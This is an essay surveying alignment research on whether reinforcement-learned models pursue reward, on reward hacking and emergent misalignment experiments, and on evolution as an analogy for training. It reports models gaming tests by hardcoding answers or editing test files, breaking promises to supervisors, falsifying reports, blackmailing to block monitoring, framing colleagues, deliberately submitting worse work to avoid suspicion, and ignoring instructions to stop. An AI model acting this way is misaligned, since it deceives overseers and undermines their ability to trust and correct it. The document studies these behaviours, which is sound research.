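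On any of these explanations, reward did not select the Python code. The rewards would have been just as likely to follow an answer without code, so they can't explain why the code spread. But if weights are calculated as Soubki and colleagues calculate them, the whole increase falls in the Price equation's selection term, because answers with code became more probable and whether a text contains code doesn't change with the model. A positive selection term therefore shows only that training redistributed probability towards a trait, and showing that reward was responsible requires changing the reward.

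The runs without clipping look like genetic drift, which is random change in the frequency of a trait. The steadier rise with clipping looks more like biased mutation, which pushes a population in one direction regardless of which members do well.

Developers face the same uncertainty when an unwanted behaviour appears during training. For example, a model might be equally good at two kinds of coding task when reinforcement learning begins, but then start doing weaker work on one of them, with the gap growing as training continues.

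Reward may have favoured the weaker work itself, or something that went with it, such as shorter answers. The training procedure may also have amplified a tendency the model already had, regardless of the rewards. Repeating the training from the same starting point with random rewards would help to separate these possibilities. If the gap grew just as much, the rewards would not have selected it. If it grew only with the real rewards, developers could change the reward for one kind of output at a time and see which change shrank the gap.

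## Whether a trained system aims at reward

Even if such an experiment shows that reward caused a habit, such as a model's writing the expected test answers into its code, it does not follow that the model writes them in order to get reward. The first claim is about the training procedure, and the second is about what the model's choices depend on. Skinner held that grain caused his pigeons' pecking, but he denied that they pecked for the sake of grain. A third claim, that the reward expresses what the developers want, is false here because they wanted working code.

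### What reward does to a policy

Many people assumed that a sufficiently capable system trained with rewards would come to aim at reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that nothing in the training procedure guarantees this. He defined a reward optimiser as a system that, when it can't have both, reliably chooses getting reward over finishing the task.

One of Turner's examples is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that got the rubbish there, such as those for recognising and grasping it. Later the robot learns that the button exists and what it does. Turner asks why the robot would then press the button itself. Doing so would train it to press buttons, but reward has not yet strengthened any computations about buttons. He adds that nobody would expect the robot to start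 pursuing blue walls just because the bin had always stood in a blue room.

The comparison with blue walls is less reassuring than Turner intends, because Reynolds's pigeons showed that a learner may learn to respond to either of two properties that always occur together. But the comparison also supports his reply to the common argument that training selects systems for high reward and so must produce systems that want it. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. Since these always occur together, an agent that wants reward does no better in training than one that wants to reach the goal or red things.

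Turner also argues that a robot that already cares about putting rubbish away could predict that pressing the button would change what it cares about, and would therefore leave the button alone. The argument works only if the robot comes to care about rubbish before it comes to care about reward.

Turner originally claimed in the essay that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but later corrected this because it is not true of policy gradients in general. An update changes whichever parameters would make the rewarded action more probable, whether or not they helped to produce it. This weakens the story of the robot, because thoughts about reward might grow stronger without having guided any action. Turner also restricted the essay to "model-free" policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly without predicting the results of each action.

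### Systems that calculate or track reward

Other methods do represent future reward. A value-based program estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Suppose a robot gets 100 for entering room C, which it can reach from room A only through room B. If the program reduces the value of a reward by 10 per cent for each step of delay, it gives B a value of 100 and A a value of 90. If the robot can also end the task in A for a reward of 20, it will go to B instead, because 90 is more than 20.

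Turner accepts that such a calculation, carried far enough, would lead an agent to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. He replies that the mathematical guarantees require far more exploration than any real agent could do. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. This is a good reply for a robot that learns only from what it has tried, but a weaker one for a robot that plans, because a planner can predict what the button would do without pressing it.

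Even a policy gradient can produce a system that tracks reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If the network has no memory and the left lever always gives the reward, training makes it pull left. When training stops and the right lever starts giving the reward instead, the network keeps pulling left. Suppose instead that the network has a memory, takes its past rewards as input, and is trained on many games in which the rewarded lever changes without warning. After training stops, this network will pull a lever that no longer gives a reward a few more times and then switch, although its parameters stay the same.

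Reward selected both policies, but only the second responds to reward when the game changes. It uses reward as information, much as Gallistel suggested an animal might. It is less clear whether it also aims at reward, because it may only be following the number in its input. Testing this would require making that number differ from the reward.

### Whether training favours wanting reward

In a comment on Turner's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task. Suppose a robot can clean 90 out of 100 rooms. In the other 10 it can only push the rubbish under a rug, and the camera used to grade it cannot see under rugs. A robot that aims at clean floors earns 90 rewards, and one that aims at reward earns 100. The two aims no longer lead to the same behaviour, so training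 can favour the second.

Steve Byrnes replied that the task and the reward may coincide in the first examples an agent meets. An agent that has come to want the task and understands its situation might then avoid cases where they differ. Christiano thought that this would require an almost perfect match between reward and task. Lukas Finnveden added that when people grade a system, it can almost always score slightly better by thinking about what they will rate highly. Byrnes answered that a slightly higher reward need not determine which policy training produces, since other features of the training procedure also favour some policies over others.

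Christiano's argument shows that a system can get more reward by aiming at reward than by aiming at the task. It does not show that aiming at reward does better than a suitable set of habits, because a robot that wants clean floors but hides whatever it can't remove also gets a reward of 100. The case for reward as a goal becomes stronger as the tasks become more varied, because a habit of hiding rubbish doesn't help with writing sonnets, while considering what the grader will reward helps with every task. Turner himself noted that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward for this reason, though he thought it would strengthen interest in the tasks just as much.

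Language models also learn in a different order from Turner's robot, which learned about rubbish first and about reward much later. A language model has read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has since accepted this and withdrawn his argument from the order of learning. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Another reason is that models have read many stories in which clever machines want reward, and may act accordingly. Developers could also probably create the goal deliberately, for example by instructing a model to pursue reward.

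He has not withdrawn the claims that reward is not a system's goal by definition and that realistic reward functions do not represent goals. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a system that mainly pursues reward.

What a model has read affects how it behaves. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discussed, but did not demonstrate, Claude's tendency to game its rewards. Depending on the documents, the models gamed their rewards more or less often. But *Demand characteristics* points out that knowing about a training signal is different from being driven by it. Dopamine reinforces people's behaviour whether or not they have heard of it, and learning about dopamine does not make them want it.

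### Specification gaming and reward-seeking

People often use the phrase "reward hacking" for both specification gaming and reward-seeking, which makes Turner's prediction look easier to refute than it is. A model that writes the expected answers into its code is gaming the specification, but it is seeking reward only if it does so because this raises its reward. Turner says that developers have seen a great deal of specification gaming and almost no clear reward-seeking. He is right that specification gaming does not establish reward-seeking, but it is not evidence against reward-seeking either, since a model that sought reward would write the same code.

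A model's written reasoning does not settle whether it aims at reward. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating it from texts about AI. It may also be aiming at reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Turner has proposed a test of whether a trained system aims at reward. Given a choice between getting the reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, the system would have to choose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. This tendency would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning rather than from instructions or demonstrations. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by rewriting the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. To show that the tendency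 came from reinforcement learning rather than from text about AI, researchers could repeat the result with a model trained without such text.

The requirement about the reward signal makes this test stricter than the 2022 definition. A system that always preferred reward to the task, but never touched the mechanism that assigns reward, would be a reward optimiser by that definition but fail the test. Failing the test would therefore be only weak evidence that a system does not aim at reward.

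Turner cites an older experiment as support. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained Claude on increasingly serious kinds of gaming and then gave it the chance to change its own reward function. It did so in fewer than 1 trial in 500, so gaming rarely spread to the reward function, at least in that model. The experiment doesn't show whether models seek reward in ways that leave the reward function alone.

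### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model seeks reward, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about what earns reward change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They altered a model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks written as if a claim were true. They did not put the claim in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it there, or recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

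Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model on documents that gave the grader and users opposite preferences between two ways of building a list in Python, comprehensions and loops. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops. In the second copy's, the preferences were reversed. The documents covered both preferences because a model that learned only that its grader prefers comprehensions might write more of them because it inferred that users like them too. The researchers then subtracted the second copy's rate of comprehensions from the first's. The result is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the users'.

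They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party every time on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks it rated a model trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader. They attribute this to that model's training, which had to overcome an existing tendency to favour the grader.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence rose from the early version to the late one, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the others against each other, so the late version had not simply become more responsive to whatever it had read.

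The most striking result came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and a leadership that wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. When the two preferences were swapped, it did so 9 per cent of the time. The early version's rates were 40 and 24 per cent. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about 68 times as high under the first description as under the second in the late version, but only about twice as high in the early one. Results were similar in a task with an incentive to falsify reports.

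This is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted, but it comes from one training run and versions that OpenAI did not release. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* discusses why the released o3 scored lower than two of the earlier versions in another test. The likely reason is safety training, which may have removed the tendency or only made it harder to see.

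The result also does not meet Turner's test. A model that breaks its promise still finishes the coding task, so it is not choosing reward over completion, and it does not tamper with the reward signal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues give a closer example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A user asked the late version for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. They chose this example by hand, so it shows that such a choice can happen, but not how often.

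Learning to game specifications can increase reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the files containing the tests. With this training, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so both models had learned something more general, though to very different degrees.

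### Pursuit of reward or learned reflexes

*Why do models task game* (2026) reports experiments that change a model's circumstances without training it further. In one, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without altering how they looked. The model could see that the automatic check on both requirements was switched off. In one attempt, it got the time down to 143 milliseconds by changing the charts, then marked the work as ready.

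Only 2 of 77 attempts went this way, so the experimenters restarted that attempt many times from just before the decision. The model often cheated again. It stopped when they added a message saying the check was back on. A message saying the check was still off had little effect. So in this case, the cheating depended on whether anything would catch it.

In another experiment, the same model had to write a function that recognises prime numbers. One of the six tests wrongly required the function to report that 7 is not prime, so an honest solution could pass only five. The model wrote in the wrong answer more often when five passes earned nothing than when they earned five sixths of the reward. But when five passes did earn something, the amount made no difference. If the model had been weighing reward against a reluctance to cheat, it should have cheated more as the partial reward shrank.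 It seems to have been avoiding total failure instead of maximising reward.

Some behaviour continued when there was apparently no reward left to gain. The experimenters told DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash that the chart project had been cancelled, that nobody would keep their changes and that no further work was needed. Both often kept trying to reduce the time, and Gemini did so even when told to end the session. This looks more like a learned urge to finish than an attempt to win approval.

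DeepSeek's statements about what it wanted were a poor guide to its behaviour. While deciding whether to write in the wrong answer about 7, it sometimes wrote "But wait, I want to pass". Including such a sentence raised the rate of cheating by only about 5 percentage points across five examples, and the data are compatible with no effect.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes that reward has instilled. Its author accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, but thinks that many of their everyday faults are reflexes. Claude Opus readily agrees that a user dislikes work that only looks successful, yet it is very hard to get it to stop producing such work. A system trying to satisfy the user, or even a careless judge of the user's satisfaction, would change its behaviour on learning this. The experiments with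 DeepSeek suggest that a single model can have both tendencies. It responded when a check returned, as a system pursuing reward would, but it also kept working after the project had ended, which looks like habit.

### The same behaviour with a different instruction

An experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), suggests that a model's reason for gaming its tests affects how it behaves later. The researchers trained models on programming tasks they could pass by cheating. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and undermine oversight. With a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to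 cheat but did not become misaligned more broadly.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and hints about how to cheat. By the end, the runs that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or frame a colleague. Without inoculation, the runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the training instructions described cheating as "aligned behavior in this case", the cheating models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

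Both groups of models earned reward for cheating on the same problems, but they behaved differently elsewhere, so a record of rewarded outputs would not have been enough to predict what training would do. A likely explanation is that one group learned to cheat against instructions while the other learned to follow them, although both produced the same kind of code.

Changing the model's stated opinions did not have the same effect. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained another set of models on some 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way of finding flaws. These models gave favourable answers about cheating, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had not been trained on such documents.

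This raises a doubt about the o3 results, because Højmark and colleagues used the same technique to change beliefs. If the new beliefs were merely shallow, they would probably have had too little influence on behaviour, not the large influence found in the late version. But Jose and Stastny's documents had effects that nobody intended, so it would be worth confirming the o3 result with another way of changing beliefs.

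The broader misalignment also appears less consistently than the cheating. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). When the prompt described the possible cheats, all four of their models learned to use them, but one, GPT-OSS-120B, showed hardly any increase in other misbehaviour. Two runs of a smaller model, Olmo 7B, differed only in their random starting point, yet one framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials and the other in 39 per cent. Golechha and colleagues also tested inoculation, but they consider the results too noisy to conclude much about it.

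Inoculation may also confine misbehaviour to certain situations without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate bad examples rather than rewarding the models' own outputs. Models trained on these examples under an inoculating instruction behaved well in standard tests, but misbehaved when the prompt contained that instruction or one of similar form, even one with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, both of which are closer to reinforcement learning.

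The same thing happened when they mixed good examples in with the bad ones. After training on a mixture that was 90 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 25 per cent when it had to write its answer as Python text. Tonneau's pigeon pecked at a green key and never at a red one, so it would likewise have seemed untrained to someone who tested it only with red.

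### Alike in training and different afterwards

A model that passes tests by cheating might value reward for its own sake. It might instead be a schemer, which has some other long-term aim and earns reward so that its developers will keep and use it. Or it might have a mixture of learned habits, such as writing in test answers when it sees tests and flattering users when they give the ratings. All three could behave identically throughout training.

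They would differ once the situation changed. A competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to score well, and in an extreme case might try to take control of the grading. A schemer would stop caring about its score once the score no longer affected its future, and might then disable oversight or otherwise try to gain power. A model with a mixture of habits would continue them where they were no longer rewarded, as DeepSeek did with the cancelled project, but it probably wouldn't carry out an ambitious plan unlike anything in its training.

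Højmark and colleagues say their test does not separate reward-seekers from schemers, because both adapt to what they think the grader wants. An experiment could try to set reward against long-term influence, for example by leading a model to believe that its developers would retrain it if it scored too well. A reward-seeker that cared only about the present task would still aim for a high score, while a schemer would deliberately score lower. But a single low score would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues mention a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that found the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A schemer might do this to avoid retraining, but a reward-seeker might also do it to avoid losing its reward.

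Sorting systems by what earned reward in training also leaves out reflection and culture. A model that thinks about its own conflicting tendencies may settle on aims that none of them would have produced alone. If many copies of a model exchange messages or share a memory, they can pass on aims that no grader rewarded.

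## What human evolution can show about machine training

Nobody can yet test the AI systems of the future, so some writers try to predict their aims from a process of selection that has already produced intelligent creatures, human evolution. Our ancestors were the people who passed on their genes, yet people today use contraception and sweeten their coffee with substances that give them no energy. A machine might likewise end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it to do. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

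1. Natural selection shaped humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. They pursue other things, such as sweet food and sex with contraception.
3. Training a machine resembles natural selection in whatever respects explain premise 2.
4. Therefore a trained machine may pursue something other than the criterion that its training used.

Inclusive fitness counts an individual's own offspring plus the extra offspring the individual helps relatives to have, with the offspring of more distant relatives counting less. Suppose a woman has two children and saves the lives of four of her sister's children. Nephews and nieces count half as much as her own children, so her total is 4. A comment on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* points out that "inclusive genetic fitness" is not a standard term in biology, where individuals have inclusive fitness and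 genes have frequencies.

Kaj Sotala criticises the argument from human evolution in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, and in the discussion below that essay he distinguishes two versions of its conclusion. He accepts the weak version, that a machine's behaviour might depart by an unknown amount from what its training favoured, but rejects the strong version, that it will by default depart catastrophically far.

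### From a technical paper to a popular book

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, asked what happens if training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. That objective may differ from the one used in training, as happened with the human brain. But the paper noted that early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw or heard, so their genome could have made them aim at genetic fitness only by containing a ready-made model of it. A machine's training data, by contrast, may contain a lot of information about the training objective.

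Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew a stronger lesson in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that natural selection had applied a very exact and simple criterion to humans without making them pursue it, and that this happened in the only case we know about. His colleague Nate Soares used the same history in 2022 for a different argument. Apes ate and mated without any idea of fitness. Their descendants became able to reason about almost anything and could have started choosing acts for the sake of fitness, but they invented condoms instead. In what he called the sharp left turn, Soares expected a machine's capabilities to spread suddenly to many new tasks in the same way, while whatever had kept its aims acceptable did not.

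Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument about goals in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Their examples include ice cream and the sweetener sucralose. A liking for sweetness once led people to nourishing food, and it now leads some of them to sucralose, which doesn't nourish them.

The arguments of *AGI Ruin* and of the sharp left turn are independent. A machine could acquire an unintended goal while improving slowly, and its abilities could jump without any change in its goals. *The Selfish Machine* discusses a third question, whether AI systems would share the selfishness that natural selection tends to produce. That depends on how much AI systems will have to compete with one another, whereas the argument about goals applies even to a single system with no competitors.

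### Whether fitness is a target

Sotala denies premise 1. He imagines breeding moths for light colour. Suppose one gene affects colour, and it comes in a light form and a dark form. Every moth has two copies. The breeder starts with 100 moths, of which 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. He finds all of the first group light enough to breed from, three quarters of the second and half of the third. That leaves 36, 36 and 8 moths. If each contributes 100 copies to the next generation, then

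light copies go from 120 to 5,400, a fitness of 45,
dark copies go from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5,

and the light form rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent of all copies. The breeder was selecting for light colour, and the two fitnesses record how strongly he favoured it. It would be odd to add that he was also selecting for fitness, since whatever he had chosen would have ended up with the higher figure.

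The arithmetic of selection is the same when birds determine which moths survive. Dark peppered moths became more common when soot darkened English cities, and light ones became more common when the air cleared. Sotala concludes that natural selection has favoured many different traits at different times, and that fitness measures how strongly it favoured each. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. If some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, trees replace bushes. Once every plant is a tree, each puts energy into its trunk that could have gone into fruit, without gaining an advantage over the others.

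A commenter in the discussion replies that selecting for particular traits and selecting for fitness are two descriptions of one process. Animals that lived through cold and warm periods were selected for long fur and then for short fur, but throughout they were also selected for growing long fur when it is cold and short fur otherwise, as some animals do. Adding more and more conditions produces a huge rule for doing whatever spreads one's genes in any circumstances, and selection favours that rule too. Animals don't follow it, because a brain that could work it out would need too many resources. A dragonfly does better with a few fixed responses that are usually right.

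Sotala is right that fitness is a summary and does not itself cause a moth to survive. His objection weakens the claim that humans have missed a target, but the argument does not need a target. Natural selection favoured a liking for sweetness because sweet foods were nourishing, and people now act on that liking even when it brings no nourishment. Sotala would answer that people are still pursuing the sweetness that natural selection led them to like. He takes this as weak evidence that a machine would also keep the aims its training favoured, especially since developers can hold the criterion constant. But training may favour aims that the developers did not intend. As the commenter says, training a machine to match human values will produce the simplest way of matching them on the training data.

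### Contraception, children and human numbers

Contraception is a weaker example than it first appears. Sotala points out that people limited their families long before modern contraception, through infanticide, neglect and other means. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who find children useful. He infers that people have always weighed a desire for children against other desires, and that natural selection produced this weighing. On this view, couples who use contraception are limiting their families as their ancestors did, but with a better method.

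Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, arguing that humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical species of great ape, measured by the number of copies of their genes. He adds that if intelligence tended to lead animals away from reproducing, we should find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped having young. He admits that we could not have observed this failure in our own species, because nobody would be here to notice it, but we have found no such ruins from other species.

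The main reply is that natural selection raises a gene's share of a population, whether or not the population grows. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene harms everyone as it spreads. Non-carriers leave 1.2 offspring each when the gene is rare, and this falls steadily to 0.8 as it becomes universal. The gene spreads the whole time, but once everyone has it, they leave 0.88 offspring each and the population shrinks by 12 per cent a generation. Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and species. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* replies that competition between genes within a population accounts for nearly all of humans' evolved design. That seems right, so the size of the human population is a poor measure of what natural selection favoured.

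In any case, the size of the human population doesn't bear on premise 2, which is about what people pursue. Soares tests this in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* by asking parents whether it matters that their children have genomes, and whether moving the children to silicon would destroy most of what the parents value. He also imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. Someone who wanted only genetic fitness would find this about the best offer imaginable. Hardly anyone would accept it, so premise 2 is true even of people who badly want children.

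Cannell's observation is more relevant to the question of danger. Creatures that didn't aim at fitness still had many descendants for a very long time, and a machine with an unintended aim might do good work as long as the work served that aim. The difficulty comes when it finds another way to achieve that aim, as people did with contraception. Natural selection can still respond to falling birth rates in the long run, since people who want large families will leave more descendants, but developers can respond to a machine's unintended aims only while they can retrain it.

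### Evolution or a single lifetime

Premise 3 has attracted the most criticism. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steve Byrnes describes how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as versatile as a human, if the comparison with evolution holds. People will run an automated search that designs a program, so nobody will understand the program it finds. That program will then be intelligent without further help from the search, just as a person can answer a question without waiting for several generations of natural selection.

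Byrnes doubted that AGI would come about in this way. He thought automated search suits programs that need little compute to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as those that recognise trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms are the opposite, since they need a lot of compute to run but rest on a few simple principles, and people have designed every important one. He therefore proposed a different comparison, in which engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the genome, training to a human lifetime, and the trained system to an adult.

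Byrnes wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and he expected that an AGI would have to keep learning while it worked. Language models have since come closer to the original comparison than he expected, because training produces a policy that its developers cannot read, and that policy then does difficult work with fixed parameters. But this does not make training more like evolution than like learning within a lifetime, because the parameters still correspond more closely to the connections in a brain than to a genome.

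In a 2022 essay, Quintin Pope applied the point to goals. Natural selection adjusted the genome, which is far too small to specify each of a brain's connections. The genome set up a way of learning and some innate rewards, and each person's goals grew out of these and their experience. Selection therefore shaped goals only indirectly, while training adjusts the policy itself. Pope also argued that human learning offers better evidence than human evolution, because humans evolved only once, in conditions we know little about, whereas we can observe billions of people learning now.

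He thought natural selection could not have made people aim at fitness. No early human had the concept, so none could have cared about it more than others did, and selection requires variation, the first of Lewontin's conditions. This obstacle doesn't apply to a language model, because its training data may already include text about rewards and its developers' intentions.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope added that people today learn their tastes in the modern environment rather than carrying them over from the savannah. A child tastes ice cream, finds it rewarding and comes to want it. So modern tastes do not show what happens when a trained system meets something unfamiliar. Ancestral and modern people differ in their tastes much as two copies of a system trained from scratch on different data would.

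This is correct about the child, but the child's innate liking for sweetness comes from an older environment. Natural selection favoured it where sweet foods were nourishing, and it still works the same way where they aren't. If engineers correspond to evolution, the liking corresponds to a reward function that they wrote with certain situations in mind. Such a reward can fit what developers want in those situations but not in others, as when a program passes its tests because the expected answers are written into it. That danger is real, but it differs from the one in the original argument, in which the reward is right and the machine acquires another aim anyway.

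Human learning also partly supports the original argument. Pope himself noted that most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward if it also killed a family member. So people do not simply aim at reward, which agrees with Turner's argument about machines. But their aims resemble what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs will probably not want a future without them, and Pope doubted that greater power would change this. Comparing training with learning over a human lifetime therefore supports the weak version of the argument and counts against the strong one. The comparison is not entirely comforting, because people can also find it rewarding to lie or to hurt others.

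In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if people's aims depend on the details of each person's learning and not on what evolution selected, then a machine's aims will depend heavily on its training data, the methods used and the abilities it has at the time. Developers change all of these with every new model, so Pope's account gives them little reason to expect the next model to have the same aims as the last.

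### How much one case can show

Some defenders reply that they need only one example. Humans are a counterexample to the belief that selecting for a thing always produces creatures that want it, whatever the differences between brains and machines. The reply is valid, but few critics hold that belief. They are mostly asking how often and how far a machine's aims will depart from its training, and one example is little evidence about either. In the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist defends the example as the only one we have of an outer process of optimisation producing general intelligence. That is true if evolution is the right outer process, but if learning is, there have been billions of examples.

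Mowshowitz argues that human history must be some evidence about AI, though he does not claim that one case is enough. If civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, with steady gains in ability, and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, he argues, it would seem crazy not to become more optimistic about AI. Since the opposite happened, we should become somewhat less optimistic.

This is sound, but the two effects need not be equally large. Suppose someone gives even odds to the pessimistic hypothesis, that selection usually doesn't give creatures its own criterion as an aim, and to the opposite hypothesis, that it usually does. The probability that humans would ignore fitness might be 0.99 under the pessimistic hypothesis and still 0.9 under the other, because early humans had no concept of fitness. Finding that humans ignore fitness then raises the probability of the pessimistic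 hypothesis only from 50 to 52 per cent, whereas finding that they pursued it would have lowered it to 9 per cent. So human history can be evidence, as Mowshowitz says, and still be nearly worthless, as Pope says. In 2022 Pope gave evolution about 4 per cent of the weight in his thinking about how aims relate to training, and human learning 60 per cent, which is more defensible than the "no evidence" of his later title.

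Reviewers of the 2025 book raised similar doubts. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called its central claim about goals "barely justified", and Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained that the book does not fully explain some of its premises. Transformer's *Book Review* questioned whether unintended aims would lead to extinction, since humans keep monkeys around even where getting rid of them might suit human aims better. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote that developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in a wide range of situations (including ones designed to make it fail), shape its behaviour in detail, look inside it to some extent, and train it away from seeking power.

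Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He agrees that developers have tools that evolution lacked but thinks them very unlikely to be enough in a race to build superintelligence. In his view, evolution illustrates how complicated the link is between what a process selects for and what the resulting mind ultimately wants, and the book does not simply infer from evolution's failure that developers will fail too. He also makes the argument without evolution. Training for success, he says, tends to produce many internal drives whose balance happens to yield success in training. He adds that current models show signs of such conflicting drives, and that developers usually suppress a fault without removing its cause, so it may return when, for example, a user switches to Portuguese.

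This version is better because researchers can test it on models. Dubiński and colleagues found evidence for its last step, since their models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training. Such results show that some corrections are shallow, but not that all must be. The book grants that the danger would be smaller if every such complication appeared early and had an easy solution. Its conclusion therefore also requires that some appear late, for example after a system has reflected on its aims or built other systems. Human evolution provides little evidence about how often developers would miss these late complications. In a comment on Bensinger's reply, MacAskill puts the risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, so he and Bensinger agree that the risk exists but disagree about its size.

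### Whether abilities will suddenly outrun aims

The sharp left turn needs separate evidence, because it concerns how fast abilities grow. Pope thinks humans became suddenly more capable because they began passing on much more of what they learned, not because their brains suddenly became much better, and that this explanation does not apply to machines. In other animals, most of what an individual learns dies with it. If a brain changes twice a second for 20 years, it changes about 1.2 billion times while natural selection takes a single step. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, culture could advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

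Developers do not waste learning on this scale, because they put most of their computing power into a few large training runs instead of training millions of small systems and deleting them. Pope compares learning from evolution to learning about car safety from a company run by insane clowns who fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers would learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

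*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* objects that this account is misleading about evolutionary history. The account is too simple in saying that other animals pass on information only through genes, since young songbirds learn their songs from adults. The calculation also depends on guesses. If people passed on a millionth of what they learned instead of a ten-thousandth, culture would be about 1,000 times as fast as genes, not 100,000 times.

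Mowshowitz makes a more damaging objection. Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or looked for new training data themselves. Mowshowitz thinks both activities closely resemble what people did when they began to teach their children. If many copies of a machine could quickly do the work of a human researcher, progress might well speed up by orders of magnitude. Human culture is therefore a reason to look for processes that feed their results back into learning, but we cannot infer from it how fast such a process would be in machines.

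A sudden gain in ability also doesn't imply that aims will go wrong. Pope listed eleven recent technical advances and eight methods for aligning AI systems, or getting them to pursue what their developers want. He expected hardly any of the advances to disrupt any of the methods. Mowshowitz replies that these advances concern systems of roughly similar ability, and that he expects the methods to fail in much more capable ones. He is right that Pope's list cannot rule this out. But human evolution doesn't show that the methods will fail either, because our ancestors never aimed at genetic fitness and so had no such aim to lose when they became more intelligent.

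### Dogs instead of humans

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* answers the 2025 book with dogs, which seem to have become friendly because people selected them for friendliness. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and what environment they live in, much as developers choose rewards and training data. According to the essay, dogs respond to human faces with more oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Most breeds rarely attack people without provocation, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

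Paul Christiano has also preferred animal breeding as a comparison. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite probably stay that way across the present range of human ability. If the breeders were careful, these traits might fail only at levels of ability far beyond that range.

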